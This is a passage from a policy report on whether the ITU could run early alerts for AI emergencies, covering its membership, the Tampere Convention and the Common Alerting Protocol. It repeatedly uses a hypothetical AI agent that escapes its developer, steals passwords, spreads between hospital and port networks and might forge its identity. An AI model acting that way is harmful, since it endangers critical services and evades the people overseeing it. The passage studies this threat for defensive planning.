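The ITU publishes two lists of its most heavily involved companies. *Platinum Sector Members*, dated August 2026, covers companies that belong to all three Sectors or pay the equivalent in fees. *Gold Sector Members*, dated March 2026, covers those that belong to two or pay the equivalent. The table compares these lists with the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of executives, political leaders and UN officials that the ITU launched in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues name only some of the Commission's roughly 44 members, so other developers may also belong to it.

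| Developer | ITU list | Executive named as a Commission member |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Platinum | Andy Jassy |
| Microsoft | Platinum | Brad Smith |
| Google | Gold | James Manyika |
| Meta | Gold | None |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Gold | None |
| Anthropic | Neither | Jack Clark |
| Nvidia | Neither | Jensen Huang |
| OpenAI | Neither | None |
| Huawei | Platinum | None |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent | Neither | None |

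The companies on neither list could still belong to a single Sector, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important sources of information about frontier AI, are not among the ITU's most involved members. China's presence consists mostly of telecommunications companies, including ZTE and the main state-owned operators. In 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology joined the Development Sector, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence became an academic member.

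A company's membership may also connect the ITU to the wrong department. SpaceX needs radio frequencies for its satellites, and the engineers who negotiate over them would be unlikely to know if an AI model had escaped its developer's control. Companies can also give up their membership, as Meta, Intel and Mozilla did in the Development Sector in 2025 (ITU, 2026). Meta was still on the Gold list the following March, however.

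ITU membership does not oblige a company to report an AI incident. Member companies pay fees and decide what to contribute to the technical work. Google or Huawei could keep a serious incident secret from the ITU and remain a member in good standing.

### AI for Good

The ITU's closest contact with frontier developers comes through AI for Good, a programme it started in 2017 to find practical uses for AI. More than 50 UN partners support the programme. Its main event, a summit in Geneva, drew over 3,000 people in 2023 and more than 5,000 in 2024. The ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, but that total includes a separate UN forum on digital development held the same week.

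The programme has produced reports, training courses, competitions for start-ups and young robot builders, and an online network of more than 55,000 members. With two other standards organisations, the ITU has also built a database of over 800 AI standards and technical publications. Most of this work helps people use AI and has little to do with what happens when AI fails.

The programme has included some safety topics. The 2026 summit covered the security of AI agents and model testing, and the ITU announced a new group to work on agents' digital identity and accountability. If agents had identities that others could check, the hospital and the port might recognise the same agent in their separate logs. That would help with verification, one of the hardest steps before an alert. But an agent that had escaped control might discard its identity or forge another, and the group is only beginning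 its work. AI for Good's published results do not include a system for reporting incidents.

The new Commission has drawn more direct criticism. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, described it as "full of Big Tech executives". Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) doubted that the Commission's members could agree on concrete goals and thought it most likely to succeed in bringing AI to people without internet access. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce and one of the Commission's two chairs, told Axios that it needed the people who build and deploy AI as well as those who make policy and represent communities. He also listed "ensuring trust and safety" among the subjects for its first meeting, along with infrastructure, health, education, food security and disaster response.

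Axios' prediction looks reasonable so far. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Commission prioritized the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The ITU's account of the first meeting mentions calls for action on trust, but no commitment by companies to share information about incidents.

The executives' presence could help an alert body, which would need to reach someone senior at a developer quickly in an emergency. But it could also make the ITU reluctant to press a company about an incident the company had not reported, because the ITU wants that company's chief executive at its next summit. Other hosts can also attract such executives. France brought executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to lunch with the G7 leaders in June.

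### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The ITU also helps run the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The UN General Assembly created both in 2025. The ITU shares the secretariat for both with UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the UN Secretary-General's office supports them.

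The ITU helped select the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. According to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments, companies and the UN. The ITU therefore cannot instruct them to investigate an incident or approve an alert.

In its first report, published shortly before the Dialogue, the panel warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. This is a good argument for early alerts, but the panel would be badly placed to issue them. It reports once a year, and its two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence. An alert that told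 governments to disconnect a network would be such a recommendation, and probably based on weaker evidence.

The ITU and UNESCO coordinated preparations for the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two aims overlap on at least one point, incident reporting. The ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* records that developing countries need help with reporting AI incidents. An alert system would be of limited use to a country that could not recognise or report them.

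Later that month, Tanner and colleagues heard mixed opinions of the Dialogue at a closed discussion among AI policy specialists. Some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, and others found it abstract. Its future is uncertain, because the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Supporters of an ITU alert service could use that session to propose a trial. However, the Dialogue is a forum for exchanging experience and building common approaches, and it cannot require anyone to report an incident.

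The ITU may be more useful for alerts in a less prominent role, as co-leader with UNESCO of a working group on AI that coordinates more than 60 UN bodies. The group could agree in advance which agency should assess each kind of incident, so that a warning about an AI-designed pathogen, for example, would go straight to the WHO.

### From meetings to information

The ITU brings people together in all these roles, but none of them entitles it to a developer's logs or test results. National bodies have come closer to obtaining such information. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. In June 2026 an executive order added a voluntary framework under which developers can give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. These arrangements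 concern testing, while an incident may begin months after a model's release. But they show that developers will agree to share sensitive material with a government body without a legal duty to do so.

The ITU could ask developers for a similar agreement about incidents, but it has less to offer in return. It does not regulate them, and it would first have to show that its staff could understand the information. A developer would also worry about confidentiality, since the ITU answers to 194 governments and many of the developer's competitors are members. National authorities are a more realistic source, but an alert about an American or Chinese model would then usually depend on whether the US or Chinese government chose to pass the information on.

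The ITU could still use its contacts to speed up verification. It could ask each company on the Commission, and OpenAI, to name a duty officer to answer its calls at any hour. If the port reported a strange agent, the ITU could ask the likely developer whether it recognised the behaviour. This would need no new treaty, but the developer could decline to answer.

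## What does the Tampere Convention provide, and has it worked?

The Tampere Convention of 1998, the main treaty in the ITU's disaster work, helps governments bring radios, satellite phones and their operators into a disaster zone. It could help a country restore its communications after an AI emergency, but it doesn't oblige any government to warn another. Only about a quarter of the ITU's Member States have joined, and even they can stop equipment at the border.

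### Equipment stuck at the border

Relief teams need communications to find out what has happened, divide up the work and keep their staff safe. A disaster often destroys the local network, so teams bring their own equipment. Governments control transmitters because they can interfere with police or aircraft radio, and spies and armed groups can use them. A relief agency may therefore need customs clearance, a licence for each device, permission to use a frequency, and visas for the operators. Several ministries may handle these permits, and the disaster may have closed their offices.

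The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) collected more than two dozen case studies and ran a global survey on such obstacles. Its *Law and legal issues in international disaster response* (2007) lists telecommunications and computer equipment among the goods that are often hard to get into a country, along with food, medicines and vehicles. In the survey, 47% of respondents had experienced difficulties with visas or work permits for staff. Among the headquarters of international humanitarian organisations, the figure was 77%. Most relief workers entered quickly, often on tourist visas, but had problems if they stayed longer than a week or two.

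The delays can be very long. More than a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, Indonesian customs reportedly still held over 400 containers of relief goods. These were general supplies, so the case doesn't show how officials treat radios in particular. The IFRC also thinks that officials often have good reason to be cautious, because unsuitable donations get in the way of useful ones.

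The Inter-Agency Standing Committee is the main forum of international relief agencies. Its fact sheet *Regulation of Emergency Telecommunications* (2014) recommends dealing with customs restrictions, giving relief workers privileged access to networks, and setting clear lines of authority for disasters. The Tampere Convention tries to deal with customs restrictions and set clear lines of authority, both in some detail.

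### Fifty parties after 28 years

Experts called for a treaty at a conference in the Finnish city of Tampere in 1991. Governments adopted the *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation* there in 1998. According to the ITU's *Annotated Text of Selected Articles of the Tampere Convention* (2007), an unofficial commentary, 76 states attended the 1998 conference and 33 signed the treaty the day it was adopted. Some delegations wanted it to take effect only after half of the UN's or the ITU's members had joined, a threshold it still has not reached, but the conference settled on 30 countries. Lithuania became the thirtieth in December 2004, and the treaty took effect on January 8, 2005, 13 days after the Indian Ocean tsunami.

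The Dutch Treaty Database's *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication resources for Disaster Mitigation* lists 50 parties, among them India, France, the United Kingdom and Canada. Another 31 countries signed but never ratified, including the United States, Russia, Germany, Italy and Brazil. China, Japan and Australia did neither. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *Tampere Convention* explains that a signature shows willingness to continue the process but doesn't bind a country.

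Many disaster-prone countries are also missing. Haiti, Nepal and Chile signed without ratifying, and Indonesia and the Philippines have neither signed nor joined. Membership has almost stopped growing. The treaty had 48 parties in February 2016, when the ITU wrote to all its Member States to encourage more to join (the ITU's *Ratification of the Tampere Convention* (2016)). Only Cabo Verde and Saudi Arabia have joined since.

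The ITU's *How to become a party or be bound by the Tampere Convention* (2025) explains that to join the convention, a country need only deposit one document signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister, though some countries need their parliament's approval first. Countries may make reservations. During the negotiations, the United Kingdom questioned the cost of keeping the inventories of equipment that the drafts required. Several EU members wanted to know which of the treaty's subjects fell under the EU's authority and which under their own.

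Countries have often supported the treaty without ratifying it. In May 2022 the United States proposed changes to the ITU's main resolution on disasters. The proposal, *Modification to WTDC Resolution 34* (2022), includes text inviting countries outside the treaty to ratify it. The United States signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

### From request to reimbursement

Suppose a cyclone destroys the phone network in Tonga, and France has satellite terminals to spare. Both countries are parties to the Tampere Convention. Tonga can ask France directly or ask the treaty's operational coordinator, who must immediately forward the request to other suitable parties. Tonga must specify what kind of help it needs and how much. It may also ask companies, charities and international organisations for help, but none of these can make a request on its behalf.

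France must reply promptly, stating what it will provide, on what conditions and at what price. The treaty sets no deadline in hours, and France may refuse. Tonga must consent before any help arrives, can turn down any part of the offer, and keeps the right to direct and supervise the work on its territory. France has to consider the severity of the disaster and the needs of developing countries, among other things, when deciding whether to charge. If it wants payment, the two governments must agree in writing on the amount, or on a way to calculate it, before the help begins. The coordinator is supposed to prepare a model agreement so that negotiations don't delay the equipment.

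Once the terminals arrive, Tonga should license them quickly or exempt them from licensing. It should not tax or seize them, and it may use them only for disaster-related work. France remains the owner, and Tonga must return them promptly. Any other party on the route must help the shipment pass through if asked, as far as its own law permits.

The French technicians receive immunity from arrest, detention and lawsuits over acts directly related to their work, provided that Tonga has accepted them. In return, they must obey Tongan law and stay out of domestic politics. Charities and companies can receive the same protection. The ITU's *The Tampere Convention* describes the 1998 treaty as the first of its kind to cover the staff of such organisations. UN officials already had immunities under older treaties, so the change mattered most to people outside the UN.

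Article 9 covers the regulatory barriers that prompted the treaty: restrictions on imports and exports, frequency use, the movement of staff and the transit of equipment, as well as slow administration. A country can revise its rules, suspend them temporarily or accept another country's technical approval of a device. It can also clear equipment in advance, which is probably the most useful option because officials can do the paperwork before a disaster closes their offices. Each party must tell the coordinator and the other parties what it has done.

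When the work is done, France submits its bill, and Tonga pays promptly if it agreed to a charge. Either government can end the help at any time by written notice.

### Why the duties are weak

Parties must reduce or remove regulatory barriers only "when possible, and in conformity with their national law". Immunities are also subject to national law, and Article 9 does not change obligations under customs and export-control law. A country that bans private satellite phones could arguably ratify the treaty and keep the ban. The ITU overstates the treaty's effect when it tells prospective members that regulatory barriers "are waived".

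Enforcement is usually too slow to free a shipment before the emergency is over. If two governments disagree about the treaty, they first consult each other. After six months they may ask a third party to mediate. Either government can seek arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice only if mediation fails or nobody requests it. Colombia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela have opted out of both arbitration and the court.

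### The coordinator and the ITU

The Tampere Convention's operational coordinator is the United Nations Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. Article 2 gives the ITU a supporting role. The coordinator is to seek the ITU's cooperation, particularly in keeping lists of national authorities and reducing regulatory barriers, and to ask it for technical support. The ITU's *A Life-Saving Treaty* also describes ITU help as provided at the coordinator's request.

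Early drafts of the convention included a separate technical coordinator, a post that the ITU could have filled. According to the ITU's commentary, the ITU did not support the idea, and the negotiators dropped it. That was decades ago, and the job did not involve judging AI systems, but it was within the ITU's field and the organisation still preferred to assist somebody else. A future Secretary-General might take a different view, but supporters of an ITU alert body shouldn't assume that the Secretariat wants operational responsibility.

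The lists of national authorities are the part of the treaty most like an alert network. Article 8 requires each party to name the authority that can request, offer, accept and end help, and an authority that can identify available equipment and staff. By 2007, OCHA had a central register of disaster resources, but repeated attempts to add telecommunications to it remained incomplete. Experts suggested giving up on inventories of equipment and collecting only the names of the authorities. Even a complete list would not be enough for AI alerts, because the treaty doesn't require the authorities to answer at night or confirm that they received a message.

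### What happens in practice

Relief workers do not treat ratification as a guarantee of access. *Information and Communication Technology (ICT)* is a practical guide from the Logistics Cluster, which coordinates supplies among humanitarian organisations. It says that a country cannot obstruct communications equipment if it has ratified the treaty, declared an emergency and accepted UN help, but warns that such countries may still find reasons to impede or refuse access. This warning is closer to the treaty's wording than the first claim. The guide adds that many countries where relief agencies work have made no commitment to join, and it advises agencies to consult local authorities, customs brokers and other relief organisations before importing anything.

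Governments can help one another without the treaty, so a fast delivery would not by itself show that it had worked. Tonga could admit French equipment under its own emergency rules, and Indonesia could do the same without joining the treaty. Measuring the treaty's effect would require comparing how long similar shipments took to clear customs in countries inside and outside it, and allowing for differences in national law. In 2007 the IFRC recommended that governments consider ratifying the treaty and that they write specific rules for telecommunications equipment before a disaster. Writing those rules probably matters more, because the treaty depends so heavily on national law.

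Much of the ITU's own disaster work is based on Resolution 34 of its development conference rather than on the Tampere Convention. The version that the United States submitted in 2022 provides for the ITU to lend communications equipment and services to governments, especially in the first phase of a disaster, but only within its available resources. Governments ask for help through contact points at the ITU's development bureau and regional offices. In 2016 the ITU also launched a network of volunteers for emergency telecommunications and a fund for rapid response.

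This arrangement is simpler than the treaty's in one respect, since it serves ITU Member States whether or not they have ratified the Tampere Convention. But it doesn't remove the customs problem, because a country that borrows equipment from the ITU must still let it in.

The ITU is one of several organisations doing this work. Another is the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, a group of humanitarian organisations led by the World Food Programme that sets up shared communications for relief workers. The United States often wants to limit what the ITU does, but it credited the ITU's development bureau with a successful role in rapid interventions alongside the cluster. It did so in a diplomatic text rather than an evaluation.

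The ITU's radio bureau is also instructed to maintain an emergency database, which holds contact details for national administrations and, where administrations choose to supply them, the frequencies available for relief work. An alert body could use those contacts as a starting point.

Disaster work remains a priority for the ITU. According to the ITU, its members revised Resolution 34 again in Baku in 2025, and the regional programmes they approved for 2026–2029 focus strongly on preparedness and crisis response. The ITU's development bureau also leads the part of the UN's Early Warnings for All programme that delivers warnings to the public, according to its *Report on activities related to Climate Change Monitoring & Adaptation* (2026).

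### Would an AI-caused collapse qualify?

The Tampere Convention defines a disaster as "a serious disruption of the functioning of society, posing a significant, widespread threat" to life, health, property or the environment. The cause may be "accident, nature or human activity", and the disaster may develop suddenly or over a long period. This definition is close to the OECD's idea of an AI disaster.

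An AI agent that disabled a country's phone and data networks for several days would almost certainly meet the definition, because people could not call ambulances and many businesses could not take payments. An outage of an hour probably would not. Nobody would need to prove that AI was responsible, because the definition covers both accidents, such as an agent escaping by mistake, and human activity, such as somebody releasing it deliberately. The treaty would avoid the problem that led Gomez and colleagues to discard the ricin case, where AI's role was unconfirmed.

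The treaty doesn't appoint anybody to declare a disaster either. The affected government requests help, and other governments decide whether to give it. Governments don't have to wait for networks to fail, because the treaty also covers preventing, predicting and preparing for disasters. According to the ITU's commentary, this allows them to use the treaty before a possible disaster, and the negotiators deliberately left the length of that period open.

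The Convention less clearly covers deliberate attacks by another state. The negotiators chose the word "disaster" over the broader "humanitarian crisis" partly because they feared that including armed conflict would put governments off. The phrase "human activity" could include a hostile act, but a government might hesitate to send technicians if it believed the AI agent was part of a war.

A successful request could bring many kinds of help, because the treaty's definition of telecommunication resources includes staff, equipment, information, training, frequencies and network capacity. In the case of the freight company's agent, a country that had shut down its infected networks could ask for satellite terminals for its hospitals and port, and for engineers to repair a phone company's switches. A team to clean a hospital's patient records would be harder to fit under the definition, unless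 its work helped to restore communications.

The Tampere Convention could work less well in an AI emergency than after a cyclone. A cyclone in Tonga would not damage France's equipment, but an AI agent might attack both countries in the same week. France would then have reason to keep its terminals at home, and the treaty would allow it to. Equipment from abroad might also run the same vulnerable software as the equipment it replaced. To rely on this kind of help, governments would have to stockpile devices that work independently of the affected networks.

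### No duty to warn

Article 3 is the part of the treaty that comes closest to covering warnings. Under it, parties cooperate to make telecommunications easier to use for disasters, and that use "may include" sharing information about natural hazards, health hazards and disasters with other countries and the public. These are only examples of how countries might use telecommunications, so a government that kept quiet about a dangerous AI agent would not break the treaty. The IFRC's *Tampere Convention* (2021) nevertheless describes the provision as an agreement to share information about hazards.

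The definitions also poorly fit the early stage of an AI emergency. Natural hazards are events such as earthquakes and floods. A health hazard can be any event that significantly threatens life or health and could trigger a disaster, so it might cover an AI agent that had started switching off hospital equipment. The theft of a model's weights would probably fit neither definition until the thieves used them.

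The Tampere Convention requires parties to give notice of who may request help, what help they will provide, which barriers they have lifted and when the help ends. Unlike the WHO's rules on disease outbreaks, it does not require a government to report that a disaster has begun. The convention's coordinator must forward requests for equipment, but is not responsible for collecting reports of danger or deciding whether they justify a warning.

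The treaty would be more useful for responding to an AI alert than for sending one. If a government were warned that an AI agent was attacking phone networks, it could request satellite terminals while its own networks still worked, and its customs officials could clear them before they arrived.

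## Can the Common Alerting Protocol carry an AI alert?

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) can carry most of what governments would need to know in the first hours of an AI emergency. CAP is a standard format for emergency warnings that both people and software can read. However, it has no standard field for the AI model involved, and it doesn't require senders to prove who they are.

### From a US proposal to an ITU standard

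In November 2000 a US government science council recommended a single method for collecting and relaying warnings of every kind of hazard. Warning services had been paying for separate software to connect each source of warnings to each siren network, radio service or telephone system. More than 130 emergency managers and engineers started work on a common format in 2001, and field trials followed in Virginia and California. OASIS, a non-profit that publishes open data standards, adopted the first version in 2004. The current version is OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010).

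The ITU adopted version 1.1 of the protocol as Recommendation X.1303 in September 2007, about five months after one of its study groups proposed it for approval. *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.1)* (2007) is technically equivalent to the OASIS text and adds a compact binary encoding, which would help on a slow satellite or radio link. Version 1.2 became Recommendation X.1303bis, *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)* (2014).

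ITU standards, including the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), are voluntary. Since January 2024, however, the technical regulations of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, have recommended that members routinely use CAP for warnings (WMO, 2024).

CAP covers only the content of a message, so the message can travel over the internet, by satellite or by radio. A single CAP message can trigger sirens, television captions and recorded phone calls, because each system converts the message into its own form.

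### Blocks and fields

A CAP message has up to four kinds of block. The alert block identifies the message, its sender and the time. An info block describes the danger and what to do about it. A resource block attaches a file, such as a map, and an area block describes the places affected. One message can contain several info blocks, for instance one for each language.

These fields matter most for an AI alert:

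- **Status** separates a real alert ("Actual") from an exercise, a technical test, a system message or a draft.
- **Message type** is "Alert", "Update", "Cancel", "Ack" (the recipient has received and accepted a message) or "Error" (the recipient rejects it).
- **Scope** is "Public", "Restricted" (for people with an operational need) or "Private" (for named addresses).
- **Category** is one or more of 12 hazard types, such as "Met" for weather or "Infra" for utilities and telecommunications.
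- **Urgency** runs from "Immediate" through "Expected" (act within the hour) and "Future" to "Past".
- **Severity** rates the threat to life or property from "Minor" to "Extreme".
- **Certainty** is "Observed", "Likely" (above about 50%), "Possible" (about 50% or less) or "Unlikely".
- **Expiry** is the time when the information lapses. If the sender leaves it out, each recipient decides.
- **References** identify the earlier messages that an update or cancellation concerns.

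Urgency, severity and certainty can each also be "Unknown".

### The freight company's agent as a CAP message

Suppose an alert body at the ITU learns on a Saturday that the freight company's agent has reached the hospital and the port. Logs from both show the same stolen passwords, and an engineer at the supplier suspects an AI agent. The body sends an alert at 03:00. It sends an update at 06:40, after an AI developer recognises its own model in the logs.

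| Field | Alert, 03:00 | Update, 06:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AI-001 | AI-002 |
| Status | Actual | Actual |
| Message type | Alert | Update |
| References | None | AI-001, with its sender and time |
| Scope | Restricted | Restricted |
| Category | Infra, Health, Transport | Infra, Health, Transport |
| Event | Software spreading between networks, AI agent suspected | AI agent copying itself between networks |
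| Response type | Assess, Execute | Execute |
| Urgency | Immediate | Immediate |
| Severity | Severe | Severe |
| Certainty | Observed | Observed |
| Expiry | 09:00 | 18:00 |
| Area | The three countries affected so far | All networks with remote links to the supplier |

The headline should be short because some devices show nothing else. OASIS suggests about 160 characters, which is enough for an alert such as: "Suspected AI agent spreading through supplier logins. Cut remote links to the supplier now." The instruction field can hold more detail, such as which passwords to change. The response type "Execute" tells recipients to carry out an existing plan, so it will be of little use to a hospital with no plan for working offline.

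The update replaces the first alert, so it must repeat everything that is still true. Recipients can answer each message with an "Ack". But software could send one automatically while the duty officer is asleep, so the body should also ask for a reply from a person.

Suppose investigators discover by noon that a criminal typed every command and there was no AI agent. The body would send a "Cancel" message that refers to both earlier messages and includes an explanation in the note field. OASIS gives a similar example in which officials withdraw an inaccurate warning, after which telephone systems stop dialling and highway signs return to normal.

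If the agent was real and engineers have contained it, a cancellation would wrongly suggest a false alarm. An update with the response type "AllClear" would be better. An issues list from OASIS (2015), which maintains the format, includes a task to clarify and standardise cancellation.

The body would also have to decide when the danger was over. Gomez and colleagues distinguish containing an incident from regaining control, repairing the technical systems and restoring normal life. An all-clear sent after containment alone might lead the hospital to reconnect while copies of the agent were still running elsewhere. If the hospital had cut its internet link, someone would have to telephone it to give the all-clear.

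### Where the format falls short

The most obvious problem is geography. CAP describes areas with polygons, circles and place codes, which suit a cyclone but not the agent, which moves between organisations that share a supplier. A circle around the port would include the fish market next door and miss a hospital 5,000 kilometres away with the same remote link. The sender can omit the area block or describe the affected networks in words, as in the update. An official would understand that description, but software that filters alerts by location couldn't use it.

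None of the 12 categories is for AI or cyberattacks. "Infra", "Health" and "Transport" describe what an AI agent has damaged, and "CBRNE" would suit a model that had helped someone make a chemical or biological weapon. An alert about stolen model weights would have to use "Security", which covers police and military matters, or "Other". The choice of category could matter a lot if a ministry's software used it to decide whom to notify. OASIS also maintains a list of standard event terms, which would be a sensible place for agreed names such as "AI agent outside developer control".

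The severity scale has a similar limitation because it measures threats to life or property. It works for a hospital outage but is less suitable for the psychological harm and sexualised images that Gomez and colleagues escalated, and it is hard to apply to stolen model weights that nobody has used yet.

CAP has no field for a model's name, version or developer. The sender can add these as "parameters", pairs of a name and a value, but each sender chooses the parameter names. One government might write "model" and another "AI system", and software would not treat them as the same field. The sender could also attach a file listing the agent's network addresses and the traces it leaves. A CAP alert can include a checksum for this file, but the checksum uses SHA-1, which cryptographers no longer trust against deliberate forgery.

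Confidence that AI caused the incident is harder to express. At 03:00 the body has observed software spreading and only suspects an AI agent, but an info block has a single certainty field. Readers could take the suspicion as fact if the field is set to "Observed", or doubt the outages if it is set to "Possible". CAP permits several info blocks with different probabilities, but a later block is not allowed to override an earlier one in the same language for the same targets, so some software might ignore the second value. A separate parameter for AI causation would be clearer.

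Confidentiality depends almost entirely on the channel used to send the message. CAP can label a message "Restricted", but it can't stop a recipient from forwarding it. A private message can list its recipients, but each of them may then see who else received it. Each message also has only one scope, so the body would have to send two messages to give every government a short warning and a few of them the technical details. It could link the two through CAP's incident field.

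### How a receiver recognises a genuine sender

CAP allows digital signatures but doesn't require them. A signature lets the recipient's software check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Software that can't check a signature must still process the message, though it should tell the user that the check failed. That rule makes sense for a tsunami siren, where ignoring a real warning could kill people, but it is riskier for a message telling governments to disconnect hospitals.

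Recipients can also consult an official list, the WMO's *Register of Alerting Authorities*, which says that the WMO and the ITU set it up together. Each country's permanent representative to the WMO is responsible for that country's entries. These identify the organisations that may issue alerts and the hazards they cover, and many give the web address where their CAP messages appear. Every authority receives a unique number under ITU standard X.674, which the ITU (2011) summarises. The UK Met Office's number, for example, is 2.49.0.0.826.0, where 826 is the UN's numeric code for the United Kingdom.

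A recipient who downloads an alert from the registered web address can be fairly confident about its origin. The number is much weaker evidence, because anyone can copy it into a forged email. However, the web address works best for public alerts. A restricted AI alert would need a password-protected feed or a different channel, and then some other proof of who sent it.

According to the WMO, in 2024 the register held at least one record for each of its 193 members, and 148 countries had updated theirs. The records vary in quality. The WMO lists the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for all 12 hazard categories, but the fields for its legal authority and CAP feed are blank. In the register's June 2026 feed (WMO, 2026), one Syrian entry has the word "Syria" where map coordinates should be. Several weather services give a Gmail or Yahoo address as their contact, which is a poor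 way to verify an urgent message about an AI agent that steals passwords.

Most of the listed authorities are weather services, but the numbering scheme can cover many other kinds. A WMO presentation mentions cybersecurity and food alerts as possible uses. According to the OID Repository, a public directory of such numbers, the WMO lets a country register any authority, whether it alerts the public or only other officials. A government could therefore register its AI safety institute now, if its WMO representative agreed.

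Registering the ITU itself would be less straightforward. *Administrative Procedure for Registering WMO Alerting Identifiers* (Dubuisson and Christian, 2010) provides a separate branch for organisations that are not countries. Registration is free and should take no more than eight weeks, but the ITU would need a country's WMO representative, often the head of a weather service, to submit its application to become a source of AI alerts.

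The ITU might not need to register as an alerting authority. A CAP alert hub collects messages from official sources and republishes them, and a presentation on the ITU website explains that a hub is not an alerting authority. A hub for AI alerts would fit the ITU's treaties well, because national authorities would still decide whether to issue an alert. The hub should keep AI alerts apart from other warnings, which are numerous. The Red Cross's hub alone collects about 5 million CAP alerts a quarter, or around 55,000 a day, according to UNDRR's *Common Alerting Protocol as cornerstone for digital MHEWS*.

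### False and forged alerts

Two American cases show that a register and signatures would solve only part of the problem. In February 2013 intruders broke into emergency alert equipment at television stations in Montana and Michigan and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising. Some of the devices still had the manufacturer's default password. Few viewers believed the warning because it was absurd, but a forged message about a failing AI system could sound plausible.

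The other case involved a genuine sender. On January 13, 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency was authorized to send alerts, so a signature would have confirmed that the message was authentic. Officials cancelled the alert within minutes, which stopped further transmission, but people who had already received it waited 38 minutes for a correction on their phones. An AI alert body should therefore write its correction messages in advance and require a second person to approve each alert, even though approval delays the alert.

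### Early Warnings for All

The ITU's main practical work with CAP is part of Early Warnings for All, a programme that the UN Secretary-General launched in 2022 to protect everyone on Earth with early warnings by the end of 2027. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) leads on understanding risks, the WMO on detection and forecasting, the ITU on delivering warnings, and the Red Cross federation on preparedness.

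Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026) reports that 136 countries, or 70%, now have warning systems for multiple hazards, 17 more than in March 2025. Death rates from disasters are 6.1 times as high in countries with weaker systems as in those with substantial or comprehensive ones. Countries with good warnings also tend to have stronger buildings and better hospitals, so the warnings probably account for only part of that difference.

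Delivery to phones is further behind. Mobile networks cover 98.9% of the world's population, but about 140 countries have no inclusive mobile warning system, according to the ITU's *Early Warnings for All* (2026). Only 38 countries use cell broadcast, which sends a message to every phone within range of a mast without needing its number. According to the WMO's *Monitoring* page, 63% of WMO members can produce CAP messages.

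By April 2026 the ITU had carried out 15 feasibility studies for mobile warning systems and 11 training courses on CAP and delivering warnings. Governments' obligations are becoming clearer. In 2025 WMO members adopted rules requiring each country to designate official providers of warnings about weather, water, climate and related environmental hazards. In August 2026 the WMO (2026) asked its members to add those providers to the register.

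This work would be most useful after a government had received an AI alert and needed to warn its own people, for example that a hospital could not admit patients. It would help less with getting the alert to the government. Weather offices have most of the experience with CAP, but they would rarely be the ones to respond to an AI alert by, for example, disconnecting a port's servers.

The programme also draws on instruments that detect hazards without anyone having to report them, a source of evidence that an AI alert body would lack. In July 2025, instruments detected a magnitude 8.8 earthquake near Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent out warnings within 10 minutes, and Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, according to Global Issues. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres complained about Africa's shortage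 of weather stations, saying, "We cannot warn people about what we cannot see." For AI, the equivalent instruments are mostly logs that belong to private companies.

### AI as a tool and AI as the danger

The ITU often discusses AI and early warning together, but nearly always in terms of how AI can improve warnings about natural hazards. It leads a group of more than 140 members on the subject within Early Warnings for All. With Microsoft and other partners, it has built a map that combines satellite images, network coverage and hazard data to find people a phone alert would miss. The ITU's *Opening Remarks, AI for Early Warnings for All* (2026) says AI models add an average of 30 minutes' notice of tropical cyclones and flash floods.

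The ITU's *New UN initiative to reduce disaster risk with AI* describes a related programme that supports research and standards for using AI to reduce the risk from earthquakes, floods and disasters that set off further disasters. None of this work involves receiving reports of dangerous AI systems. It gives ITU staff experience with warning software and contacts in disaster agencies, but little practice in working out why an AI agent has escaped control.

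### Two formats closer to the subject

The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in February 2025, covers much of what CAP leaves out. Its 29 criteria include the AI system, the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the industry. National authorities could compare their reports more easily if they used it. But the framework is meant for reporting and studying incidents, not for giving operators urgent instructions such as which equipment to disconnect, and a full report would take too long to complete while an agent was spreading.

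For cyber threats, OASIS publishes another format, Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), which security teams already use. A STIX file describes an attack as a set of linked objects, including the malicious software, the weakness it exploits and the technical signs it leaves. Security software can read the file and search a network for those signs. Individual objects can also carry a confidence score from 0 to 100 and markings that limit who may see them. Both features are more precise than their CAP equivalents.

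STIX would describe the freight company's agent well, because the agent behaves much like malware. Version 2.1 has no standard object for an AI model, although users can add one as an extension. STIX would be a poor choice for explaining to a minister why the government should act, or for describing an incident that leaves no traces on a network, such as a model giving somebody instructions for a weapon.

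The alert body could use the formats together, sending a short CAP message to every government and a STIX file to the technical teams that need it. An OECD report under the same incident number could follow once investigators had established the facts.

### Would an AI profile be enough?

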